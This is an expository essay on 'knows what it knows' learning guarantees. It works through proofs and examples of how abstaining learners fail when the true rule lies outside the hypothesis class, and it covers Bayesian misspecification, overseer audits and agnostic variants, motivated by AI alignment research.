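# Whether "knows what it knows" guarantees survive wrong models and rich environments

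## What a knows-what-it-knows guarantee promises

A program that learns from examples normally answers every question, even those unlike anything in its training. Machine learning researchers have also studied programs that may abstain from answering. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) compares such a program to a general practitioner with a puzzling patient. Referring the patient to a specialist takes time and money, but a wrong diagnosis can be much worse.

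A "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learner must be accurate every time it predicts, and it may abstain only a limited number of times, however long it runs. The limit rules out a learner that avoids errors by always abstaining, and the accuracy requirement rules out one that abstains when its confidence is low but is sometimes confidently wrong. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the framework to isolate what several algorithms had in common in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. The KWIK definition formalizes how one of these algorithms, Rmax, keeps track of what it has learned. Rmax estimates the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and it separates the estimates it can already trust from those that need more data.

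### The protocol

A run starts from a set X of possible inputs, a set Y of possible outputs, and a hypothesis class H, which is a set of functions from X to Y. These functions are the candidate rules the learner considers. Two numbers complete the set-up: ε, the largest error a prediction may have, and δ, the largest acceptable probability that the run fails. The learner knows all of this. The environment, which the theory treats as an adversary, then picks the true rule h* from H and keeps it hidden. Rounds follow, each with the same steps:

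1. The environment picks an input x and shows it to the learner.
2. The learner outputs either a prediction ŷ or the symbol ⊥, meaning "I don't know".
3. If the learner predicts, ŷ must lie within ε of the true value y = h*(x). A single prediction outside that margin makes the entire run a failure.
4. If the learner outputs ⊥, it sees the label y, or a noisy observation of it. It sees a label in no other case.

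The total number of ⊥s must stay below the abstention bound B(ε, δ), which the literature calls the KWIK bound. Li and colleagues want this bound to be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H.

A biased coin illustrates the roles of ε and δ. The learner has to state the coin's probability of heads, and it sees one flip each time it outputs ⊥. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its true value, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) flips are enough. For an estimate within 0.1 of the truth (ε) with a 5% chance of failure (δ), the learner abstains 185 times and then answers every time. So δ limits the chance that unlucky flips mislead the learner, not the fraction of its answers that can be wrong.

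The definition takes h* from H, or as Li and colleagues put it, "we assume the target function is in the hypothesis class". Learning theorists call this assumption realizability. H may contain wrong rules as long as it also contains the right one. Li and colleagues also require the abstention bound to hold when h* lies outside H, but concede that the predictions need not be accurate in that case. A learner with the wrong class could therefore use up its abstentions and then answer wrongly, and the protocol would not correct it because labels arrive only after ⊥.

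### Inputs from an adversary

The guarantee assumes that an adversary may choose the inputs, even for a navigation task or a warehouse robot, because an agent's behaviour affects what it sees next. An agent that comes to believe a certain road is fast will take that road and meet whatever lies along it. The inputs therefore depend on the learner's past outputs in ways nobody can write down as a fixed probability distribution. "Adversarial" here only has to mean that the bound holds for every possible sequence of inputs, including the one that the agent's own choices produce.

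Older theory handles this differently. In PAC learning ("probably approximately correct", due to Leslie Valiant), the learner first receives a batch of labelled examples and then has to perform well on new inputs from the same fixed distribution. If the distribution changes, the guarantee no longer holds. In Nick Littlestone's mistake-bound model, an adversary picks the inputs, as in KWIK, but the learner must answer every time and the theory limits the number of wrong answers. No one can say when the last mistake will come, which may be acceptable for a spam filter but is less so for a surgical robot.

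Like PAC learning, KWIK limits errors, but more strictly, since a PAC learner may still err on a small share of inputs. Like the mistake-bound model, it allows arbitrary inputs. KWIK is at least as hard to satisfy as the mistake-bound model. Balsubramani proves this in one line by taking a KWIK learner with bound B and making it guess wherever it would have abstained, which gives a learner that makes at most B mistakes. The converse fails, for some classes by an exponential margin, because a correct guess doesn't count toward the mistake bound, whereas every abstention counts toward the KWIK bound.

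### Known and unknown costs on a small graph

Li and colleagues motivate the framework with an agent that travels repeatedly from a source to a sink along one of three paths. Each edge has a vector of three binary numbers, which the agent can see. The cost of crossing an edge is the dot product of that vector with a fixed weight vector w = [1, 2, 0]. The agent cannot see w, but it observes the cost of each edge it crosses. It aims to make as few trips as possible on paths other than the lowest-cost one.

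Each path contains four edges with the vector [1, 1, 1], at a cost of 3 apiece. The middle path adds one edge [1, 0, 0], which costs 1, for a total of 13. The top path adds two edges [0, 0, 1], which cost nothing, for a total of 12. The bottom path adds [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] and comes to 14. (Li and colleagues first print 15 for the bottom path, but their own derivation a few lines later gets 14, and so do the vectors.)

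Suppose the agent begins with the middle path, which has the fewest edges. It learns that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. Ordinary regression then returns ŵ = [1, 1, 1], which fits these data perfectly. With these weights, the predicted costs are 14 for the top path, 13 for the middle and 14 for the bottom. The agent therefore stays on the middle path forever, though it costs 1 more per trip than the best path, and never makes the observation that would expose the error. This happens even though the data contain no noise and the true weights are in the class, because many weight vectors fit equally well (any vector with first entry 1 whose other two entries sum to 2) and the regression returns only one of them.

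A KWIK learner works out which costs are the same for every w that fits the observations. The vector [0, 1, 1] equals [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], so its cost must be 3 − 1 = 2. The bottom path must therefore cost 14, and the agent can rule it out without having walked it. The vector [0, 0, 1] is not a combination of the two observed vectors, so its cost could be anything, and the learner outputs ⊥. The agent provisionally treats the unknown edge as free, tries the top path, and observes a cost of 0. It now has three linearly independent vectors, so it can solve for w, and it takes the top path from then on.

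The learner abstains only on a vector outside the span of those it has seen. Each such vector adds a dimension to the span, which can have at most d dimensions, so the learner abstains at most d times (three in this case), even though the class of possible weight vectors is infinite. Noise makes this bound much worse. The best bound that Li and colleagues could cite for noisy linear regression grows as d³/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors.

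In this example, the agent responds to ⊥ by assuming the best about the unknown edge and trying it, which is sensible when a bad path is only a few units longer. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, points out that such optimism presumes later gains can make up for early mistakes, and that a self-driving car cannot make up for a fatal crash. Safety researchers who borrow from KWIK mostly keep the learner but have a person supply the label after a ⊥, so the agent does not have to find out by acting.

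### Learning by elimination

A simpler method, which Li and colleagues call the enumeration algorithm, works for any finite class with noise-free labels. The learner keeps a list, called the version space, of the hypotheses that match every label seen so far. At the start, this list is all of H. When an input arrives, the learner computes each remaining hypothesis's prediction. If the predictions are all the same, it outputs that answer. If any two differ, it outputs ⊥, sees the true label, and removes every hypothesis that predicted wrongly.

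Their illustration is a bar with n regular patrons. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is also there. The owner doesn't know who plays which role and wants to predict from the list of those present whether a fight will break out. With three patrons, A, B and C, there are six possible assignments of the two roles. On the first night A and B come in. There will be a fight if C is the peacemaker, and no fight under the other four assignments, so the learner abstains. A fight breaks out, which leaves two hypotheses, both with C as peacemaker. The next night A and C come in, a group the owner has never seen together, and the learner correctly predicts peace because both hypotheses imply it. On the third night A comes alone. The two hypotheses now give different predictions, so the learner abstains again. No fight breaks out,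 so B must be the instigator. After abstaining twice, the learner can predict the outcome for all eight possible groups.

The proof that this always works has two halves. Accuracy comes first. The learner strikes off a hypothesis only when it contradicts a true label, and h* never contradicts a true label, so h* stays on the list throughout. Whenever the list is unanimous, its answer is therefore the answer of h*, which is the truth. As for the count, the learner abstains only when at least two hypotheses disagree, and at least one of those must be wrong, so every abstention shortens the list by one or more. The list begins with |H| entries and never drops below one, since h* is always on it. The learner can therefore abstain at most |H| − 1 times. ∎

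For the bar, |H| is n(n − 1), so with ten patrons the learner abstains at most 89 times. A learner that merely memorized outcomes, with no hypotheses about instigators and peacemakers, might need to abstain once for each of the 1,024 possible groups. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that there is exactly one instigator and one peacemaker. Both halves of the proof depend on h* being on the list, so neither holds if two patrons start fights. Balsubramani also stresses that keeping an explicit list of every surviving hypothesis can take an exponential amount of memory.

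### Why alignment researchers took it up

Researchers who worry about highly capable AI systems turned to KWIK because it was one of the few existing results that offered the kind of guarantee they wanted. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues sought guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes" in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They conceded that such a guarantee would seem extreme in most uses of machine learning, but argued that safety-critical systems need it, and cited KWIK as a precedent.

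The first of Taylor and colleagues' eight research problems is inductive ambiguity identification, the problem of building a system that detects when its training data leave a case undetermined and then asks the user. They explain it with an old parable in which the US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well because all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so it has learned to measure brightness. The story may never have happened (in other versions the network looks for tanks hidden in a forest), but Taylor and colleagues also report a case from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. His laboratory had a classifier that identified insects on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy by using the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day each slide was made.

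If a KWIK learner's class included both "the user cares about tank type" and "the user cares about brightness", the two hypotheses would conflict on a picture of an American tank in bright sun, so the learner would output ⊥ and wait for a human to label it. Other methods have weaker guarantees. Much of active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples a human should label, assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as past ones, but Taylor and colleagues observe that the Soviets might start to disguise their tanks once they heard about the classifier. Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of candidate answers that contains the true one, say, 95% of the time, needs an assumption only slightly weaker. It also allows the set to miss the true answer the other 5% of the time, and even one such error might be intolerable.

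Yudkowsky (2015) had described the problem a year earlier in *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, on Arbital, a wiki with many pages on AI alignment. He was less sure that query learning captures it. He imagined a system that has already settled on brightness as its concept and queries the user about random fields of pixels at intermediate light levels. The baffled user answers "not a tank" each time, and the system infers that tanks require strong sunshine. All of its many queries are about where to draw a boundary within the wrong concept. Yudkowsky wanted a system that detects when more than one concept is plausible. In KWIK terms, the second concept must already be in H for any disagreement about it to arise.

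A reader on Arbital objected that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could work out what the human would say about a sunlit American tank, so the difficulty is getting the system to care, not its ability to do induction. The reply was that we can't assume this ability in a system that is still learning by induction what a "user" is or what a user wants. The objector agreed, and added that easier inferences could guide harder ones if someone thought carefully about how far to trust the first inferences. That division of labour seems right to me, but we would still need to find a guarantee for those first inferences.

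Arbital's *Reliable prediction* applies the idea to human judgment. Suppose developers have a powerful but not especially reliable system for predicting how a person would answer yes-or-no questions. They want to use its predictions when these are trustworthy and the person's answer otherwise. The page describes a learner that consults 100 experts, at least one of which is good. Each expert gives a probability for "yes". If the predictions of all the experts with a good record so far are within ε of one another, the learner outputs one of them. Otherwise it outputs ⊥, sees the person's answer, and uses it to score the experts.

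This is enumeration with noise, and the noise means the learner may need many more answers. One "yes" does not refute an expert who had put the chance at 30%, so the learner cannot eliminate an expert after a single answer. Li and colleagues' algorithm adds up each expert's squared error over the rounds where experts disagree, and eliminates an expert only once the gap between their errors is convincing. With k experts, its abstention bound is of order (k/ε²) ln(k/δ). For 100 experts and ε = 0.1, the factor k/ε² is already 10,000, before the logarithm and the constants. This is a worst-case bound, and a typical run might need far fewer questions, but that is a lot for a person to answer to choose among 100 candidates.

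Taylor and colleagues did not think KWIK was ready for their intended use. Efficient algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and low-dimensional linear functions, and they called the realizability assumption strong. It is hard to believe that anyone could write down a class certain to contain the exact rule for what a person would approve of. Li and colleagues had ended their paper by listing the unrealizable case, where the true rule is not in H, as an open problem. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) wrote in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* that a major limitation of the framework was its restriction to learners that can represent their environment without error.

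The natural repair is to make H bigger, but this also raises the bound on abstentions, |H| − 1, and a finite number of abstentions can still outlast any deployment. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study agents that can abstain and ask a mentor, a trusted overseer, what to do. They prove that in general an agent either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. So even if H were known to contain the truth, a second question would remain: how useful is the guarantee if the abstentions never run out?

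## How the guarantee fails when the true rule is outside the class

Under misspecification, when no hypothesis in H is exactly right, a KWIK learner can stay within its limit on abstentions and still lose its accuracy. Once it stops abstaining, it gives wrong answers without anything to distinguish them from right ones.

### A bar without a peacemaker

Consider again the bar from Li and colleagues, with three patrons, A, B and C. Let (A, B) stand for the hypothesis that A starts fights and B prevents them. Suppose that a fight actually breaks out whenever A is present, and nobody can prevent it. This rule is not in H, because every hypothesis in H includes a peacemaker. The enumeration algorithm might then run as follows.

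| Night | Present | Remaining hypotheses that predict a fight | Output | What happens | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (A, B), (A, C) | ⊥ | fight | (A, B), (A, C) |
| 2 | A, B | (A, C) | ⊥ | fight | (A, C) |
| 3 | A, C | none | "no fight" | fight | (A, C) |

The learner abstains twice, within its limit of five, and then predicts peace on a night with a fight. It gets no label after a prediction, so (A, C) stays on the list. It will repeat the mistake whenever A and C both come, with or without B. It is right about the other six of the eight possible groups, so a casual check could easily miss the problem.

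The learner can also be wrong before it has abstained at all. If all three patrons come on the first night, all six hypotheses predict peace, because they all assume that one of the three is the peacemaker. The learner has observed nothing that supports this assumption.

In the run above, the learner at least ends with one of the two best hypotheses available. (A, B) and (A, C) are each wrong about two groups, and the others are wrong about four or six. The result can be worse. Suppose A fights only when C is present and B is absent. Then (A, B) makes only one error, which is to predict a fight when A is alone. But if A comes alone on the first night, the learner abstains, sees no fight, and permanently deletes (A, B). If C comes alone next, the learner abstains again and deletes both hypotheses with C as instigator. It now confidently and wrongly predicts a fight when B comes alone. After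 one more abstention, when A and B come together, it is left with (B, A), which is wrong about three groups. Deleting a hypothesis after one contradiction is safe when the true rule is on the list, but otherwise it can remove the best approximation.

### Why the learner never finds out

With two possible labels and no noise, a learner that uses enumeration on a wrong class never sees a label that none of the class's hypotheses can explain.

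The proof is short. The learner sees a label only after it outputs ⊥, and it outputs ⊥ only when at least one remaining hypothesis predicts "fight" and at least one predicts "no fight". Whichever label arrives, some remaining hypothesis predicted it and stays on the list. The list starts with at least one hypothesis, so by induction it never becomes empty. ∎

The two-label argument doesn't use the true rule, so it holds even if the labels come from coin flips. The earlier proof of the limit of |H| − 1 abstentions used h* to show that the list never empties. The two-label argument shows this without h*, so the limit holds whatever the true rule is.

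A better analysis of the same labels would not help, because every surviving hypothesis matches all the labels seen so far. If any one of them had been the true rule, the learner would have seen the same data.

### When the version space can empty

Li and colleagues' algorithm checks for an empty version space, which would prove that h* is not in H. The check is useful only if the learner receives labels that its hypotheses can fail to explain.

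One way to get them is to reveal the label after every round. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum use this protocol in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* to study learners that may make a few mistakes. In the bar, the learner would find out about the fight on the third night and delete (A, C), leaving the list empty. Enumeration predicts only when all remaining hypotheses agree, so one wrong prediction refutes them all, and the learner makes at most one mistake before the alarm.

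That is a good result for a bar owner, who will notice a fight anyway and can tolerate one bad forecast. It is much less useful for a system that acts on its predictions of what a person would approve of, because the person's opinion may stay unknown unless somebody asks, and the system's one mistake may be catastrophic.

A larger set of possible labels can also help, because two hypotheses can then disagree and both be wrong. In another example from Li and colleagues, the learner must predict the straight-line distance from any point on a plane to a hidden point c. Each label places c on a circle around the input. Two circles normally leave two candidates for c, and the label of a third input off the line through the first two rules one out, so the learner abstains at most three times. If c is at (3, 4) but the labels are walking distances along a street grid, the inputs (0, 0), (6, 0) and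 (0, 8) all get the label 7. The first two circles cross at about (3, 6.3) and (3, −6.3), which lie 3.4 and 14.6 from the third input. No position for c fits all three labels, so the learner discovers that its class is wrong before it makes any predictions.

Numerical labels don't always provide such a check. The learner for linear costs, from the navigation example, requests labels only for vectors that are linearly independent of those it has seen. Whatever labels these vectors receive, some weight vector w fits them. If the true cost were quadratic, this learner would collect its d labels, solve for w, and never detect the error. It needs all d labels to determine its d weights, whereas the distance learner has three labels for two coordinates and can use the extra one as a test.

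### Bayesian learners can become certain and stay wrong

A Bayesian learner reweights hypotheses instead of deleting them after a single contradiction. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observed data, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior distribution. The learner could abstain while its posterior is spread over hypotheses that disagree, and one odd label would rarely do much damage. But when the true rule is outside the class, the learner's uncertainty can still vanish while its predictions remain wrong.

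The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence determines what the posterior approaches. For a true distribution P* and a hypothesis P, it is the average of log(P*(x)/P(x)) over data x drawn from P*. It is zero when the distributions are the same, and large when P gives low probability to things that often happen. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove that for independent data from a fixed source, the posterior concentrates around the hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth. Their theorem requires the prior to give enough weight to the neighbourhood of that hypothesis and limits the complexity of the class. Converging to a wrong hypothesis can be harmless. For example, a regression that wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still find the right curve.

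Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give a simple example of the harm that can result when the true rule is outside the class. A learner considers two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time, and starts with equal belief in each. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and every tail divides them by four. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, heads will outnumber tails in the long run, and the posterior probability of the 80% hypothesis will approach one. The learner becomes almost certain of an estimate that is 20 percentage points too high.

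If the coin is fair, the two hypotheses are equally wrong, but the learner rarely stays undecided. In more than a third of runs, 100 flips split 55 to 45 or more unevenly, which puts the odds at over a million to one in favour of one hypothesis. As the flips continue, the learner keeps swinging from near certainty about one wrong hypothesis to near certainty about the other. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that the posterior of a misspecified model may end up confined to a set of several hypotheses without ever settling within it.

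The same thing happens in the bar example if each hypothesis allows for occasional exceptions, all groups are equally likely, and the learner sees every outcome. The hypotheses (A, B) and (A, C) are then equally close to the truth. The learner confidently predicts peace when all three patrons come, whichever of the two it currently favors.

### A regression that gets worse with more models

Even convergence to the closest hypothesis can take very long or fail. Grünwald and van Ommen showed this with ordinary linear regression. For each data point, they tossed a fair coin. On heads, they set all the inputs and the output to exactly 0. On tails, they drew the inputs at random and set the output to 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise. The learner averaged over linear models that used anywhere from 0 to 50 inputs. The models' only false assumption was that the noise was equally strong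 everywhere. The class contained the correct regression function, and the points at 0 lay exactly on it, so they should have been easy to fit.

Up to about 100 data points, the squared error of standard Bayesian prediction was roughly three times that of the best model in the class. The learner gave most of its weight to models with too many inputs, and it was overconfident, with larger errors than its posterior implied. It took longer to recover with 100 possible inputs than with 50. The additional models did no harm when the noise assumption was true. A larger class that still lacks the truth can therefore do worse than a smaller one, which matters for the plan of making H bigger until it is safe. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the data to cause trouble, and leave open how often real data behave this way.

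The failure comes from averaging over models. At the easy points all inputs are 0, so models with very different coefficients predict nearly the same value, but elsewhere their predictions vary widely. The average of many bad models is therefore narrow at the easy points and wide elsewhere, which resembles the uneven noise that no single model can represent. This average can assign higher probability to the data than the best single model does, so Bayesian updating favours it even though its squared error is worse.

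The proposed remedy is a tempered posterior, in which the learner raises the likelihood (the probability of the data under a hypothesis) to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior. Setting η = 1 gives standard Bayesian updating, and with η = 0 the learner learns nothing from the data. In the fair-coin example, η = 0.1 reduces odds of a million to one to about four to one.

Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes algorithm chooses η by trying a range of values and going through the data in order for each. It measures how well a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior would predict the next outcome, and keeps the η with the best total score. If it scored the average of all the hypotheses instead, it would pick an η close to 1, because the average can predict well even when the individual hypotheses predict badly. In the misspecified regression, SafeBayes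 needed about twice as much data to reach a given error as it did with a correct model, which is close to the best one could expect when half the points carry almost no information. With a correct model, it did slightly worse than standard averaging.

SafeBayes is an improvement for this kind of regression, but it does not restore the KWIK guarantee. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time and the only hypotheses are 20% and 80%, a learner using any fixed η above zero still becomes nearly certain of 80%, only more slowly. SafeBayes also needs the outcome of every round, which a KWIK learner doesn't get once it starts to predict. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”* (2017) that neither tempering nor SafeBayes can handle some forms of misspecification.

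### How much depends on the choice of hypotheses

Alignment researchers have argued about the same weakness in an online discussion of learning human concepts by asking questions. One participant suspected that the method's success depended mostly on the choice of H. The method's proponent largely agreed and gave a toy example. A system has four hypotheses: cancer is good, cancer is bad, QALYs (quality-adjusted life years, a measure of health used in medical economics) are good, and QALYs are bad. It asks whether removing a tumour is good, and the programmer says yes, which leaves "cancer is bad" and "QALYs are good". It then asks whether killing everyone is good. The programmer says no, which leaves only "QALYs are good".

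The proponent conceded that the method works very badly if the hypothesis class H lacks the hypothesis the programmers want. If H contains it, and no mistaken answer removes it, the system either finds it or fails gracefully by reporting that it is uncertain.

The toy example shows how strict this condition is. Without the two hypotheses about QALYs, only "cancer is bad" is left after the question about the tumour. Killing everyone would end cancer, so the system predicts that this is good and has no reason to ask. The second question prevented this mistake in the original example, but it depended on a rival hypothesis that happened to be on the list. The objector also complained that "killing everyone" is a high-level and ambiguous concept. The proponent accepted this too, agreeing that the system must already describe the world in terms that match the programmer's before it can ask such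 a question.

### Auditing confident predictions

A learner can detect misspecification to some extent by sometimes asking for labels at random, even when it is confident. Li and colleagues mention earlier algorithms that do this and limit the expected number of both mistakes and requests. Because these algorithms make mistakes, they can't serve as KWIK learners as they stand, and Li and colleagues leave open whether they could be modified to do so.

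Suppose that a fraction p of the learner's confident predictions are wrong, and that an overseer checks m of them chosen at random. The probability that all m checks miss the problem is (1 − p)^m. To bring this below δ, the overseer needs

m ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − p),

which is about ln(1/δ)/p when p is small. In the bar, if all groups are equally likely, the learner with only (A, C) left is wrong a quarter of the time, and 11 audits will expose it with 95% probability. An error rate of 1% takes 299 audits, and a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995. For an error that occurs once in a million predictions, the overseer needs about three million.

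These figures assume that the overseer is always right. If overseers mislabel 1% of cases, one disagreement proves little. They would have to distinguish a disagreement rate of about 2% from one of 1%. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, that takes roughly 1,500 audits instead of 299.

The learner also detects the problem only after it has started making errors. Suppose it audits each confident prediction with probability q, using a coin flip that the environment cannot predict. Each wrong prediction then has probability q of exposing the problem, so on average up to (1 − q)/q wrong predictions go through first. With q = 1%, that is up to 99 errors. This bound doesn't depend on how rare the errors are, since rarer errors are only spread over a longer time. To keep the bound at one error or fewer, the learner would have to audit at least half of its confident predictions.

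A constant audit rate also violates the limit on abstentions, because the requests never end. Letting the rate fall over time is a poor solution, because errors can then take too long to detect. If the learner audits round t with probability 1/t, it makes only about 14 audits in a million rounds. It will eventually catch an error that affects 1% of its predictions, but it needs around 10^130 rounds to do so with 95% probability.

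No scheme with a finite limit can avoid this problem in general. Take any KWIK learner that abstains at most B times, audits included, and give it N different inputs labelled by some hypothesis h in H. The probabilities that it abstains on each of these inputs add up to at most B, so for at least one input x the probability is at most B/N. Now change the true rule on x alone, so that it falls outside H. The learner sees the same labels as before until x arrives, so it behaves in the same way. It abstains on x with probability at most B/N, and otherwise, except for its permitted failure probability δ, it predicts h(x), which is now wrong. With B = 100, N = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the learner makes this mistake at least 94% of the time. ∎

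Audits are therefore useful against errors that are common but do little harm individually, and the overseer can calculate in advance how many to run. They offer little protection against a single exception that matters a great deal. Even when an audit finds an error, it shows only that H is wrong, and an enumeration learner then has no candidate rules left.

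## Guarantees for approximate and partial hypotheses

A designer who doubts that H contains the exact truth can instead assume that some hypothesis in H is always nearly right, right with a few exceptions, or right about only part of what happens. As Balsubramani notes, KWIK's accuracy requirement makes no sense when h* lies outside H, so a weaker assumption has to come with a weaker guarantee. These guarantees are called agnostic because they compare the learner with the best hypothesis in H without assuming that this hypothesis is perfect.

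### When some hypothesis is always close

*Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* relaxes the KWIK framework by allowing a nonzero approximation error. Suppose the labels are numbers and some hypothesis g in H is within D of the true value on every input. The learner is given D but not g. If the class is finite and the labels contain no noise, enumeration needs only two changes. The learner deletes a hypothesis when its prediction differs from an observed label by more than D, and it abstains when the remaining hypotheses' predictions for an input span more than 2D. Otherwise it predicts the midpoint of their range.

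For example, a mentor rates plans from 0 to 10, and D is 0.5. Three hypotheses predict ratings of 6, 6.8 and 7.5 for a plan. These predictions span 1.5, more than 2D, so the learner abstains. The mentor's rating is 6.4, so the learner deletes the third hypothesis, which missed by 1.1, and keeps the other two. For the next plan, these two predict 3 and 3.8, and the learner answers with the midpoint, 3.4. The true rating must lie between 2.5 and 4.3, so the answer is off by at most 0.9.

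The learner never deletes g, because g never misses a label by more than D. When the learner predicts, the remaining predictions span at most 2D, so the midpoint is within D of g's prediction, which is itself within D of the truth. The error is therefore at most 2D. When the learner abstains, the highest and lowest predictions are more than 2D apart, so no label can lie within D of both, and the learner deletes at least one hypothesis. Since g always remains, the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times, as in ordinary enumeration. ∎

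No learner can guarantee an error below 2D in general. Suppose a class contains two constant hypotheses, −D and +D, and every label the learner sees is 0. Both hypotheses miss every label by exactly D, so neither is ever ruled out. On a new input, the truth may be as low as −2D if −D is the good hypothesis, or as high as +2D if +D is. Any prediction could therefore be wrong by 2D or more, and a learner that guarantees a smaller error has to abstain on every new input.

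The designer also has to choose D. If D is too small, the learner may delete g and then make larger errors than the guarantee allows. The learner can detect that D is too small if a numerical label differs from every remaining hypothesis's prediction by more than D. It can then double D and start again, but such a label may never arrive, and restarting doesn't correct the predictions it has already made. If D is too large, the guarantee is weak. On a scale from 0 to 10, a constant prediction of 5 is always within 5 of the truth, and a guarantee of twice that error allows any answer.

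### Why linear functions are harder

Linear functions are among the few classes with efficient KWIK learners, but learning is much harder when the target is only approximately linear. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* found that learning with approximate hypotheses can be substantially slower even in simple problems.

The learner from the navigation example computes the cost of any vector that is a linear combination of vectors it has seen. Suppose the true costs are only within D = 0.1 of a linear function, and the learner has seen the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). The vector (0, 1) is 100 times their difference, so the learner predicts that its cost is 100 times the difference between their costs. If one observed cost was 0.1 above the linear function and the other 0.1 below, the prediction is off by about 20.

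A more careful learner abstains until it has seen enough inputs that point in roughly the same direction as the new one. Let the inputs have length at most 1 and the weight vector length at most M. After n abstentions, on inputs x₁ to xₙ, the learner computes the matrix

V = λI + x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. For a new input x, the quantity xᵀV⁻¹x measures how poorly the past inputs cover the direction of x. The learner abstains if it exceeds 1, and otherwise predicts by regularized least squares, which fits a linear function to the labels with a mild preference for small weights.

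Each abstention more than doubles the determinant of V. This determinant starts at λᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions here, and n inputs of length at most 1 can't raise it above (λ + n/d)ᵈ. It follows that

n ≤ d log₂(1 + n/(dλ)),

so the number of abstentions grows roughly in proportion to d. As for accuracy, the prediction is a weighted sum of the n labels, and the squares of the weights add up to at most 1. Label errors of up to D can therefore shift the prediction by at most D√n. With λ = (ε/M)², the preference for small weights adds at most ε, and the truth's own distance from the linear function adds another D. The total error is at most D(1 + √n) + ε, which grows like D times the square root of the dimension, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 dimensions and ε at 1% of M, the learner abstains at most about 1,740 times, and its error is at most about 43D + ε.

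A cleverer learner can't remove this dependence on the dimension without abstaining a huge number of times. High-dimensional spaces contain enormous sets of vectors that are almost perpendicular to one another. In 1,000 dimensions, one can find about six million vectors of length 1 such that any two have a dot product between −0.25 and 0.25 (vectors with random signs in each coordinate will do). Suppose the environment presents these one at a time and labels each 0. When a new vector x arrives, the best weight vector could still be 4D·x, which predicts 4D for x and a value within D of 0 for every earlier vector. The true value at x may differ from the prediction by up to D, so it may be as high as 5D or, by the same argument with the sign reversed, as low as −5D.

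A learner that guarantees an error below 5D therefore has to abstain on all six million vectors. If the true function were exactly linear and the labels had no noise, the learner would need at most 1,000 abstentions. For any fixed multiple of D, the number of abstentions needed grows exponentially with the dimension d, and it becomes manageable only when the guaranteed error is at least about √d times D. With 10,000 features, the best linear rule must therefore have roughly a hundredth of the error that the designer will accept in the learner's predictions.

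### What approximate models mean for agents

The agent in the navigation example assumed the best about an unknown edge and tried it. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) describes how the same strategy turns any KWIK learner of the environment's behaviour into an agent. If the agent's plan leads somewhere the learner outputs ⊥, the learner receives a label, and this can happen only a limited number of times. Otherwise, the agent relies only on accurate predictions and acts almost optimally. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* shows that an efficient learner leads to an efficient agent even when the model can only approximate the environment.

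The agent is then also only approximately optimal, and small errors in the model can add up. If an agent predicts the cost of each edge to within 2D, its estimate for a path of T edges can be off by 2DT. It may underestimate the cost of a bad path and overestimate the cost of the best one, so it can choose a path that costs up to 4DT more than necessary. With D = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra cost can be as high as 4 units.

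Errors about where an action leads can do more damage, because one wrong prediction affects every later step. Suppose an agent can earn up to one point at each of 100 steps, and its model is wrong about the next state with probability 0.001 per step. Its estimate of the total can be off by about 5 points. With an error probability of 0.01, it can be off by about 37.

*Agnostic System Identification* (2012) replaces closeness on every input with a condition on the training data. The agent learns a model of the system and computes a policy from it. If the model has low training error and the data came from a good exploration distribution, the policy can do nearly as well as any other, even if the real system lies outside the model class. The designer can measure the training error, but it is harder to know in advance whether the data cover the situations that good policies lead to, because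 the agent is still trying to find those policies.

Li (2025) writes in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that researchers lack a strong theoretical understanding of how much data reinforcement learning needs when the state space is large and the agent has to generalize.

### A limited number of exceptions

When labels are yes or no, coded as 0 and 1, bounding the size of each error doesn't help, because a bound below 1 allows no errors and a bound of 1 allows an error every time. The designer can instead assume that some hypothesis g makes at most m errors during the run. The learner counts each hypothesis's errors on the labels it sees and deletes a hypothesis at its (m + 1)th error. As in enumeration, it predicts only when all remaining hypotheses agree.

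The learner never deletes g, since g never makes m + 1 errors. If a unanimous prediction is wrong, g was wrong too, so this happens at most m times. Each abstention reveals a label that at least one remaining hypothesis failed to predict. At most m of these errors belong to g, and at most m + 1 to each of the other |H| − 1 hypotheses. The learner therefore abstains at most

(m + 1)(|H| − 1) + m = (m + 1)|H| − 1

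times. ∎

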